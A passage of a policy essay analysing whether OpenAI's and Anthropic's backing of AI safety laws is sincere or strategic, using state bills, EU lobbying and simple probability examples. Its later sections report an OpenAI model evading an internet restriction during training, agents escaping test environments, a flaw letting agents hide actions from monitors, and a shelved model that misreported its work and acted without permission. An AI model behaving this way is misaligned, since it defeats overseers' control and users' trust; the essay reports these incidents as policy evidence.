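| A weak plan can make a company liable after a catastrophe | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 gave Anthropic nearly everything it had wanted except liability. Anthropic then backed SB 315, which brought back the 72-hour deadline it had tried to remove in 2024 and the audits it had worried about. SB 315 was stricter than SB 53, which Anthropic already had to follow in California.

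### Who fought the Illinois audits

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, testified against the audits. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called them an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers.

The text doesn't support Kudon on this, because only companies with revenue above $500 million need an auditor. He made a better argument about the future, that small companies could meet the definition of a frontier developer by building on large open models. The law counts the computing power used in both the original training and later modifications, so a start-up that adapted a very large open model might qualify. It would then have to publish information and report incidents, but the law's main penalties apply only to large developers. Kudon also predicted that $500 million would become a modest sum as the industry grew. Legislators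 could raise the threshold, but they may not.

Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz among its partners, opposed the bill too. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". TechNet, another industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standards. The NYU centre thinks this objection is weak, because the 2028 start date gives auditors time to prepare and the auditor only checks a company against its own promises.

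Google's membership in a trade group is weaker evidence of its position than its own letter would be. Still, a group representing several of the world's richest companies tried to stop a law that would be costly only for very large companies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants safety rules in order to exclude competitors.

Auditors may be the most likely to profit from SB 315. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told WIRED that developers might use the Big Four accounting firms, or smaller research organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. Accounting firms would be plausible bootleggers if they lobbied for the audit clause.

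In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills, which addressed the complaint about untested auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, with requirements for their expertise and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

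OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed both bills. Their support for SB 813 is less informative than their positions on SB 315, because companies can ignore SB 813's voluntary framework. Developers that must hire an auditor in Illinois might also benefit from a register of qualified auditors in California, and a company that has already passed an assessment might win customers from one that hasn't.

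### The push for national rules

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, would save companies the cost of following many different state laws. But it can come with strict national rules, weak ones or none, and a company that objects to a "patchwork" of state laws could want any of the three. Amodei complained in 2026 that most of the industry had recently wanted preemption with no national rules.

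In 2024, OpenAI asked for national rules in place of state ones, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane was still making that argument when SB 53 became law. In May 2026, he told WIRED that the company's AI policy now focused on passing a series of similar state laws. If large states adopt nearly identical rules, a company saves most of what it would save under a single national law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have already created something close to a national framework.

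This strategy fits OpenAI's commercial interests quite well, since it lost little by supporting laws it already had to follow elsewhere. But it also explains why Kudon complained that the audits broke an understanding that three states would adopt the same framework. If OpenAI had only wanted to save money, it should have objected to the audits too.

Illinois also tried to reduce the burden of following two sets of rules. Its emergency agency must name any federal law that requires similar audits and is at least as strict as the state's rules on reporting incidents. A developer can then comply with Illinois law by obeying the federal one. This gives companies much of what they say they want from preemption, if they accept equally strict national rules.

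Anthropic's position on preemption has been steadier. In 2025 it said national rules would be best but still endorsed a state law. In February 2026 it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something stronger, and by November Amodei wanted a national minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Both companies would rather be regulated federally, but Anthropic would not give up state laws in exchange for a weak federal one.

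OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position in September 2026, when Lehane called for mandatory national rules. His proposal went beyond the state laws by including a government evaluation before release. It was also firmer than OpenAI's 2024 letter, which supported national regulation but did not name any duty that OpenAI would accept.

The accord that AI companies reached with the White House on September 29, 2026, was voluntary. A company pays no fine for breaking a voluntary promise, and the promise can't raise the costs of a competitor that stays out. It is therefore of little use to a bootlegger, except perhaps as an argument that mandatory rules are unnecessary.

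### The record against the prediction

The table gives the positions on four state bills. It omits the RAISE Act because the industry did much of its bargaining over that law in private.

| Bill | What it would mean for large developers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Tests before release, audits, shutdown ability, liability | Opposed it | Rejected the early version; thought the amended one probably worth its costs | Both wrote letters criticising it |
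| SB 53 (California, law 2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports | Preferred national rules but didn't publicly oppose it | Endorsed it | Neither publicly supported it |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Protection from liability for catastrophes | Backed it, then disowned the shield | Opposed it | Unclear |
| SB 315 (Illinois, law 2026) | Much the same as SB 53, plus annual audits and fees | Endorsed it | Endorsed it and sought amendments | A trade group with Google as a partner opposed it |

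Profit explains most of the opposition. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought SB 1047, which would have cost them money and exempted most of their smaller competitors, and OpenAI initially backed a bill that would have limited its liability. These companies behaved like an ordinary industry that dislikes regulation, not like bootleggers. In 2024 the largest companies and the start-ups were mostly on the same side, even though critics of such rules usually say they help large companies at the expense of start-ups.

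OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is harder to explain this way, because the law raised OpenAI's costs and didn't push any small developer out of the market. The law might still hurt a competitor with revenue just above $500 million, but an audit of its safety plan probably wouldn't cost enough to put such a company out of business.

OpenAI may have had other commercial reasons. It had just embarrassed itself over SB 3444, polls showed that voters wanted more regulation, and the large AI companies were preparing to go public, according to WIRED. Supporting a modest law can also prevent a stricter one. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania told Schweikert that modest standards like these might "get locked in as the long-term norm". A company that supports a modest law for this reason is trying to limit the harm regulation does to it, rather than to raise its rivals' costs.

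OpenAI may also have endorsed the bill out of genuine concern about safety. It did so in May, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July can't have been a reason.

Both companies became friendlier in 2025, when SB 53 replaced SB 1047, and stayed that way in 2026, when Illinois added audits. If only cost mattered, their support should have fallen in 2026. Part of the explanation is that even SB 315 requires much less of a developer than SB 1047 did. Both companies had also grown a great deal, so the same paperwork took up a smaller share of their income. But this should apply even more to Google, which was far richer than either of them and didn't endorse SB 315.

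Anthropic's position on liability is the hardest to explain by the profit motive. It asked for more liability in 2024 and opposed a liability shield in 2026, though the added liability would have applied to it and the shield would have protected it. Anthropic may have expected to be more careful than its competitors, so that liability would cost them more. That would be a form of raising rivals' costs, but it would work only if Anthropic is more careful. None of the three state laws lets victims sue over a violation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so Anthropic has not yet been subject to the rule it asked for.

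## How to tell sincere support from strategic support

Anthropic's support for liability remains untested. The same difficulty arises with any company, because whether its support for a rule is sincere depends on what it would do in circumstances that may never arise.

Support is sincere if it would continue after the rule began to cost the backer money, and strategic if it would end when the gain ended. A company can fall between the two. If it would give up $10 million for a safety rule but not $1 billion, its support is sincere up to a limit, and most people's principles probably have a limit too.

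Defining motives by behaviour also covers cases of self-deception. An executive may honestly believe that the country needs a rule that happens to exclude his competitors, then start to doubt it when legislators amend it to let them in. His support was strategic even though he never lied. So Gary Marcus may have been right when he said at the 2023 hearing that Altman's fears were physically apparent, and OpenAI's support for licensing could still have been strategic.

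People within a company can also disagree. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He wanted a pause in development, which was more than Anthropic had asked for. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies treated his post as a chance to highlight their own safety work. Townhall suspects a campaign because Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before he posted, and an Anthropic investor directs money to the groups whose leaders first spread the post. The timing of the *Journal*'s story suggests that Coxon planned his publicity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did.

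Arguments about Anthropic's motives are mostly about who wins internal disputes when safety costs money, and the company's decisions are better evidence of that than its essays.

### When support reveals a motive

Let g be the money a company expects to gain from a rule, with a loss counted as negative. Let S be the value the company puts on the rule's benefit to the public, in the same currency. A strategic company ignores S and backs the rule if g is above 0. A sincere company backs it if g + S is above 0.

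| What the company expects from the rule | Strategic company | Sincere company |
|---|---|---|
| A gain | Backs it | Backs it |
| A loss smaller than S | Opposes it | Backs it |
| A loss larger than S | Opposes it | Opposes it |

Support distinguishes sincere companies from strategic ones only in the middle row, where g is negative and smaller in size than S. In the earlier example, the rule that exempted the small company cost each large company 250, so g was −250 and only a large company with an S above 250 would have backed it. Without the exemption, the large companies profited from the same rule, so their support would not have shown whether they were sincere.

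S can also be negative if a company thinks a rule would harm the public. A sincere company may then oppose a rule that would make it money. Anthropic did something like this in Illinois when it opposed a bill that would have shielded it from lawsuits over catastrophes. A strategic company would have backed the bill or kept quiet, unless it cared more about looking responsible than about the legal protection.

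A company that opposes a safety rule may still be sincere about safety. It may think the rule costs too much for the good it does, which puts the company in the bottom row. Critics who call a company a hypocrite for opposing one bill often overlook this possibility.

Outsiders rarely know g, which is the harder problem. In the worked example without an exemption, each large company gained 25 if the rule cost 250 but lost 200 if it cost 200. An analyst who misjudged the cost by a fifth would have misread the company's support.

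### Backing a rule that won't pass

A company may support a rule it would hate to follow because it doesn't expect the rule to pass. Suppose the rule would cost the company 250 and has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the expected cost is 12.5. If the good publicity from supporting the rule is worth 20, a strategic company has an expected gain of 7.5. It would stop supporting the rule once the chance of passing rose above 8 percent, because the expected cost would then exceed 20.

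Even 12.5 is too high unless the rule had no chance of passing without the company's endorsement. If the chance would have been 5 percent anyway, the endorsement costs the company nothing. The expected cost is 250 multiplied by how much the endorsement raises the rule's chance of passing. A company whose backing lifts a bill's chances from 40 to 60 percent takes on an expected cost of 50, so publicity worth 20 no longer explains its support.

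Economists call an act like this a costly signal, which reveals a motive because someone without that motive wouldn't find it worth doing. Few of the AI companies' endorsements qualify, because neither SB 53 nor SB 315 seems to have depended on any single company's support. Anthropic's hedged letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 comes closer, because he hadn't yet decided whether to sign the bill.

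### How much one piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule gives how much a company's support for a regulation should change the estimated probability that the company is sincere. Suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 strategic ones, and 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the strategic ones would back a certain regulation. Of the 170 backers, 90 are sincere, so learning that a company backs the regulation raises the probability that it is sincere from 50 to only 53 percent.

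Now suppose 70 of the sincere companies and 20 of the strategic ones would back a different rule. About 78 percent of its 90 backers are sincere. Fewer sincere companies back this rule than the other one, but a company's support for it is better evidence of sincerity because most strategic companies don't back it.

The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. Someone who starts out thinking that only 20 percent of AI companies are sincere should raise that to 22 percent after the weak evidence and 47 percent after the strong evidence. This may be why the same endorsement convinces one reader and not another, though neither has made a mistake.

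The percentages are guesses, because nobody has 200 companies to count. Estimating them is still useful, because anyone who offers an endorsement as proof of sincerity then has to say how many strategic companies would have done the same. It is also easy to count one piece of evidence several times. If Anthropic decided to become known as the careful company, that one decision could explain its endorsements, its gifts to Public First Action and its chief executive's essays.

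Five questions can help to find evidence that a strategic company would be unlikely to produce:

1. Did the belief come before the profit?
2. Do the company's private requests match its public words?
3. Does its support survive changes that remove its advantage?
4. Does it bind itself before it asks the law to bind everyone?
5. Does it give up revenue?

### Altman's posts of 2015

Altman's statement about superhuman machine intelligence and human survival, which Senator Blumenthal quoted in 2023, comes from the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. The sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, is more useful here because it is about regulation. In it, Altman wrote that the US government and all others should regulate the development of such systems, and that the United States would need a new agency to do it. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* covered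 the proposal on March 6, 2015. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that led the open letter against SB 1047 nine years later.

Altman wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do, without having to reveal their methods. Beyond some checkpoint, the law might require developers to work on computers with no network connection and let outsiders review parts of the code. A person would also have to approve each step by which a program improved itself. This approval requirement is close to the compulsory wait that Amodei proposed in November 2026. Altman thanked "especially Dario" for reading the drafts.

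In March 2015 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so neither Altman nor Amodei had a model to protect. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the AI safety movement as a web of people whose connections go back a decade, and treats this as a reason for suspicion. Altman's acknowledgments show part of that web, since they also name Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. But people who came together over a worry before there was much money in it were probably worried before they had a financial interest.

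A sceptic can point to other lines in the post, where Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" and proposed plenty of funding for groups that followed the rules, especially those doing safety research. OpenAI, founded later that year, presented itself as such a group. Altman would have needed a lot of foresight to write the post for OpenAI's benefit, but people who believe their own side should go faster can easily start to plan a business around that belief.

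When he wrote the post, Altman also thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, so the rules he proposed would not have cost his portfolio companies any money for years.

There is good evidence that Altman did not invent the danger to sell a product. That evidence tells us much less about OpenAI's position on any particular rule, because people can keep a belief but stop acting on it. In 2015 he dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country get there first, because American companies had a "huge head start". By 2025 he thought the lead was short and told the Senate that requiring approval in advance would be disastrous. The shorter lead may be why he changed his mind, or it may be an excuse.

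### OpenAI in Brussels

Private lobbying earns a company no publicity, so a strategic company loses one of its main reasons to ask for rules it doesn't want. If all of its private requests would reduce its own regulatory burden, its public requests deserve less trust.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to get the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. *TIME* published the story on June 20, 2023, after Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation.

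Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The EU was then writing its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. The official record says the employees were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, a seven-page white paper with four main requests:

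- The Act should exempt providers of general-purpose systems that forbid high-risk uses, check regularly for misuse and take reasonable steps against it.
- The Parliament should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its text could pass for a person's. The Act's labelling rules would be enough.
- A change that made a system safer should not require a new official assessment.
- The high-risk categories for employment and education should not cover minor uses, such as drafting a job advertisement or exam questions that a person would then check.

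The version the Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, favored OpenAI. It left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Their developers got a shorter list of duties, such as risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo about OpenAI. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties, so it's unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

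Daniel Leufer, of the digital rights group Access Now, thought the white paper amounted to asking officials to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. He pointed out that the company boasted about its safety measures, then refused when someone proposed making them a legal minimum. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI did offer to make regular checks for misuse a condition of the exemption. A Commission official complained that at the June meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

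There is a respectable case that OpenAI was sincere. Its white paper discussed GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4, and a draft law that sorted systems by their uses. The licences Altman later proposed to senators were for more capable models, so someone could sincerely hold both positions. The white paper also identified a real flaw in the draft. A provider that had forbidden high-risk uses would lose its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, which would have rewarded companies for not looking for it. The white paper also stated that AI needed oversight "beyond industry alone", though OpenAI could tell officials that without giving anything up.

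The US government also opposed these duties. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes its warning that compliance would be very burdensome for every general-purpose provider and sometimes impossible, because a supplier may not see what its customers do with a system. The government had American companies to protect, so its agreement is not independent support. Its argument also fits OpenAI rather badly, because OpenAI was one of the suppliers best able to comply. OpenAI told the EU that customers reached GPT-3 through its own servers, so it could watch how they used the model and stop repeated abuse.

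The exemption OpenAI suggested would have suited it for the same reason. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't check regularly for misuse the way a company that runs its model on its own servers can. OpenAI may not have intended this advantage, but a company seeking it would have liked the wording.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the white paper at officials' request and that the Act and the technology had changed a lot since. That is true, and the paper came eight months before Altman's testimony. But in May 2023 Altman still had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

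Nearly every company whose support was strategic would have sent that white paper, and so would a fair number of sincere ones. If 95 out of 100 strategic companies and 60 out of 100 sincere ones would have sent it, the probability that OpenAI was sincere would fall from 50 percent to 39 percent. That is a meaningful drop, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, as headlines about the story suggested.

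### Taking the advantage away

The ideal test would be whether a company still supports a bill after an amendment removes what the company stood to gain and changes nothing else. Such amendments are rare, so the usual substitute is to check whether the company itself proposed giving up the advantage.

In 2023 OpenAI supported, on paper, an exemption that would remove the advantage regulation could give it over small rivals. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed how to regulate AI far beyond human ability. According to a passage that the blog Jabberwocking quotes, they wanted to let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

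Jabberwocking argued that the offer was empty because it would also have cost OpenAI nothing. The blog estimated that superintelligence was perhaps 20 years away, so a law that applied only to superintelligence would not have regulated anything OpenAI was then selling. In the terms used above, g was about zero, and OpenAI's support was not evidence of its sincerity either way. The same proposal would cost more now that employees of the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

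Anthropic has also supported exemptions for small companies, both in its own policy and in the state laws. Amodei's September 2026 essay asked for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability. Townhall sees a different advantage in this, arguing that audits suit a large company better than liability does.

That may be so, but the omission doesn't fit Anthropic's record. Its 2024 letter on SB 1047 and Amodei's second essay both favoured liability. But Anthropic also endorsed SB 315, which creates none. It apparently backs liability when someone proposes it but doesn't insist on it.

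A better experiment would focus on the evaluators. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", and he named METR as an example. David Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

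Hot Air goes further and says that Anthropic and its circle control, in one way or another, all the institutions involved. Shared donors and a marriage don't amount to control, and METR has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, though not necessarily Anthropic. But a company that chooses its own examiner from among people it knows well has an advantage over a newcomer that doesn't know them.

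Legislators could remove this advantage without reducing safety. An amendment could let a government agency assign evaluators to companies and exclude any with financial or family ties to the company they examine. Anthropic has accepted part of this principle. Its policy calls for a "disinterested" outside reviewer, and Amodei's five principles allow for government testing. If Anthropic backed the amendment, the charge about METR would be much weaker. If it instead argued that only a few familiar groups could do the work, Sacks would have better evidence than he has offered so far.

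### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A company that restricts itself before it knows whether its competitors will do the same accepts a disadvantage that a strategic company would normally avoid. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first.

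Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens by explaining that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

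Some promises remain, but they depend on competitors. They concern highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor that will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, delaying if necessary. Beyond these promises, the company publishes goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

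Anthropic's conduct looks strategic in light of the earlier example of two laboratories, in which slowing down benefited each one only if both did it. A strategic company in that position would welcome a joint slowdown but never promise to slow down alone. Anthropic withdrew its promise to slow down alone, then campaigned for a joint slowdown.

The timing also makes the pledge look less sincere. For more than two years it presumably earned Anthropic goodwill among recruits, customers and legislators, and the company gave it up when it began to expect that keeping it would be expensive. A pledge dropped at that point is much like support for a bill with a 5 percent chance of passing, because both can earn goodwill at little expense.

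But a sincere company might have done the same. A pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival releases a similar model a few weeks later. Here g is a large loss and S is small, so sincere and strategic companies both carry on. The sincere company could still highly value a law that slowed everyone, and ask for it while refusing to pause alone.

Publicity doesn't explain the change, which was bound to bring Anthropic bad headlines. Legal risk might partly explain it. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a state can penalise a company for breaking its published plan, the company has a reason to write a vaguer one. However, Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so a strict voluntary pledge need not have created a legal risk.

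The pledge was never very binding. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer can propose changes to the policy, which then need the board's approval. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Because the pledge was so easy to rewrite, making it is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, and dropping it is weaker evidence of cynicism. Strategic companies would probably have dropped it more often than sincere ones, but not much more often.

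A company can also profit from binding itself to a standard first if the standard later becomes law, as Il Foglio argued about outside evaluators. Self-restraint is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when the company is also asking legislators to impose the same restraint on others, as Anthropic nearly always is.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

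During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Concern for safety explains OpenAI's pause in training quite well. The company looked for security holes, found some that mattered, and resumed training once it judged them closed. The doubt is over relying on OpenAI's own judgment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI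 said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Liability would also have been enough to justify the pause, so a purely strategic company would probably have stopped too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it had kept training after another escape and somebody had suffered serious damage, it would have struggled to defend itself in court.

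Publicity is a weaker explanation for the pause. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the pause when the Associated Press asked what AI companies gain from warning about their own products, and the agency noted that the company needed new capital before a stock market listing. But OpenAI could not announce the pause without disclosing the escape, and a company that wanted only good publicity would have preferred to announce neither. Eleven days is a noticeable delay in a close race, but the pause was also a relatively small sacrifice because OpenAI stopped its research and kept selling its products.

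Shelving a product comes closer to giving up revenue. On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, says the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. It calls the decision a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety.

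GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when that could have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

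These faults would worry both people who cared about losing control of AI and people who cared only about customers. A business that hands an AI system a long task wants to know what it did, and might sue if it deleted records or broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had more reason than usual to expect this because the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier. So liability is a strong explanation here, and so is the commercial one that the product had a defect.

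Publicity is a better explanation for OpenAI's announcement than for its decision to scrap the model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and weeks after Altman had endorsed calls for a slowdown. Companies often abandon unreleased products without telling anyone, so OpenAI didn't have to give an interview about this one. But if the model was ready to sell, scrapping it for publicity would have been expensive.

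Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI the difference between what the model would have earned and what OpenAI's other models earned in its place, including any sales lost to competitors. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and OpenAI had added two more models the week before and said that others were coming soon. OpenAI hasn't said how much revenue it gave up. If the amount was small, most strategic companies would have shelved the model too. For example, if 80 out of 100 sincere companies and 60 out of 100 strategic ones would have done so, the decision would raise the probability that OpenAI is sincere from 50 to 57 percent.

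OpenAI could strengthen this evidence by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's test results next to those of the model it eventually releases instead. If the later model scored better on honesty and on staying within its authority, the standard was real. If it scored about the same, OpenAI had either lowered the standard or shelved the earlier model for another reason.

Anthropic similarly postponed its next model's training from November. OpenAI was responding to an escape and failed tests, whereas Anthropic said it was improving security and alignment in advance, which counts in its favour. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air, and new shareholders don't usually welcome product delays. A company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would not have postponed its own model while they carried on. The postponement is therefore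 evidence against the charge implied by a joke that Hot Air reproduces, that Amodei's essay should have been titled "We Must Regulate My Competition".

That argument assumes that Anthropic could have started in November. If it was short of chips, or if the research wasn't ready, it would have had to wait anyway and gave up nothing by doing the safety work in the meantime. Outsiders' only evidence of the original schedule is Anthropic's own statement.

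## Whether a self-interested backer makes a rule worse

Even if someone proved that Anthropic's only reason for backing any safety law was to make money, legislators would still have to decide whether the laws were any good. That depends on the harm each law prevents and the money it costs, not on the company's reasons for backing it.

### The case for ignoring motives

In the earlier worked example, a rule that drove the small company out of the market was worth having only if it prevented more than 487.5 of harm. That figure came from the companies' costs and the price customers paid, so it would have been the same whether the large companies campaigned for the rule, fought it or didn't know about it.

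In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that students with no scientific training had learned a worrying amount about how to cause a pandemic from an hour with chatbots. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and their suppliers might do more good than controls on language models. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so they may now offer more help than Wikipedia does. Finding out requires testing the models, and evidence about an AI company's motives would not help.

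Judging a bill by its backers would also be easy to exploit. If an unpopular company's endorsement counted against a bill, the company could sink a bill it disliked by endorsing it.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition of regulatory capture from social science. Under this definition, capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, whatever the industry's motive. A rule that benefits the public is therefore not capture even if companies successfully pushed for it, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without any help from industry.

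The R Street Institute holds that a coalition has the same results whether or not its members are sincere. If so, the common accusation that a rule has a greedy backer doesn't show that the rule is bad, and critics still have to work out what the rule costs and what it prevents.

### What an interested backer can change

The problem with this argument is that a legislator never fully knows a rule's effects when she votes on it. They depend on definitions she may not understand, regulations that an agency hasn't written yet, and how strictly officials will enforce the rule. If she knew all this, she would learn nothing more from a list of the bill's supporters, but since she doesn't, the list is evidence about the effects she can't foresee. Similarly, a house buyer has good reason to check the roof if the seller paid for the survey, even though the survey may be accurate.

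An interested backer can influence a rule's details, the information behind it and its enforcement.

R Street explains that companies can use their technical knowledge to influence the details of a law. They can propose legal definitions of "developer" and "user" that shift compliance costs onto others, or ask for subsidies and loan guarantees. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may simply want the law to make their competitors do what the large companies already do.

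Information is harder to police. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the people who know, and in AI those people work for dominant companies with their own interests. The same former staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to. An expert at a British think tank added that technical debates exclude groups that have a stake in the outcome but employ no engineers.

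Experts with a stake in a rule can also improve it. In a 2022 white paper for EU officials, for example, OpenAI identified a flaw in their draft. A company may be the only party that knows a proposed test doesn't work.

Finally, a company that fails to get the wording it wants in a rule can still try to influence how officials enforce it. Staff at a foundation told Wei and colleagues that some old rules, such as those against racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, had gone unenforced against technology companies for up to ten years because enforcers didn't understand what the companies were doing. Another interviewee expected AI companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules, because the official interpretation of a single line could decide whether a company survives.

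A company's interest in a rule matters most when outsiders can't check the rule's effects for themselves. Anyone can find out which developers have revenue above $500 million, so it makes little difference who suggested that figure. But if a clause lets an agency accept any safety method it considers equivalent to the official one, nobody can tell in advance whom the clause will favour, so it is reasonable to ask which company wanted it.

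Self-interested opponents influence a rule's details too. During the private negotiations over New York's RAISE Act, somebody got the audit requirement removed. A reader who looks only for clauses that companies added would miss the ones they took out.

### Scrubbers and the ozone layer

Two older environmental rules show how much the details can matter. One, from 1977, required new US coal-fired power stations to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Yandle calls this the best example of bootleggers profiting from a rule that Baptists supported. Producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated the rule, but it did not benefit miners of low-sulphur western coal, people who paid electricity bills or, in some cases, people who wanted clean air.

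Yandle doesn't explain how a clean-air rule could disappoint people who want clean air, but an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a power station emits 100 units of sulphur dioxide a year if it burns dirty coal and 25 if it burns clean coal, and a scrubber removes 80 percent. A new station with a scrubber and dirty coal emits 20. A new station with clean coal and no scrubber emits 25, only slightly more, and is much cheaper. But if the cost of the scrubber leads the owner to keep an old station running on dirty coal for another ten years, that station emits 100 a year, when a new one burning clean coal would have emitted 25.

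Yandle gives no figures for what the rule cost or how much pollution it prevented, and the case supports his theory, so his account calls for some caution. But the clause is hard to defend as a way of cleaning the air, because a limit on emissions would have let owners choose between scrubbers and cleaner coal.

The usual example of a coalition with a good result is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The chemical company DuPont made large quantities of these chemicals, called CFCs, and came to support limits on them. People often say it did so because it expected to sell the replacements, but confirming this would take evidence of what DuPont's managers expected, and when. A company takes little risk by backing limits once it has a replacement ready, but may take a lot by backing them earlier.

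Even if industry support for the Montreal Protocol was entirely self-interested, the treaty still limited ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. The two rules differed in ways unrelated to their backers' greed.

| | Scrubber rule (1977) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|
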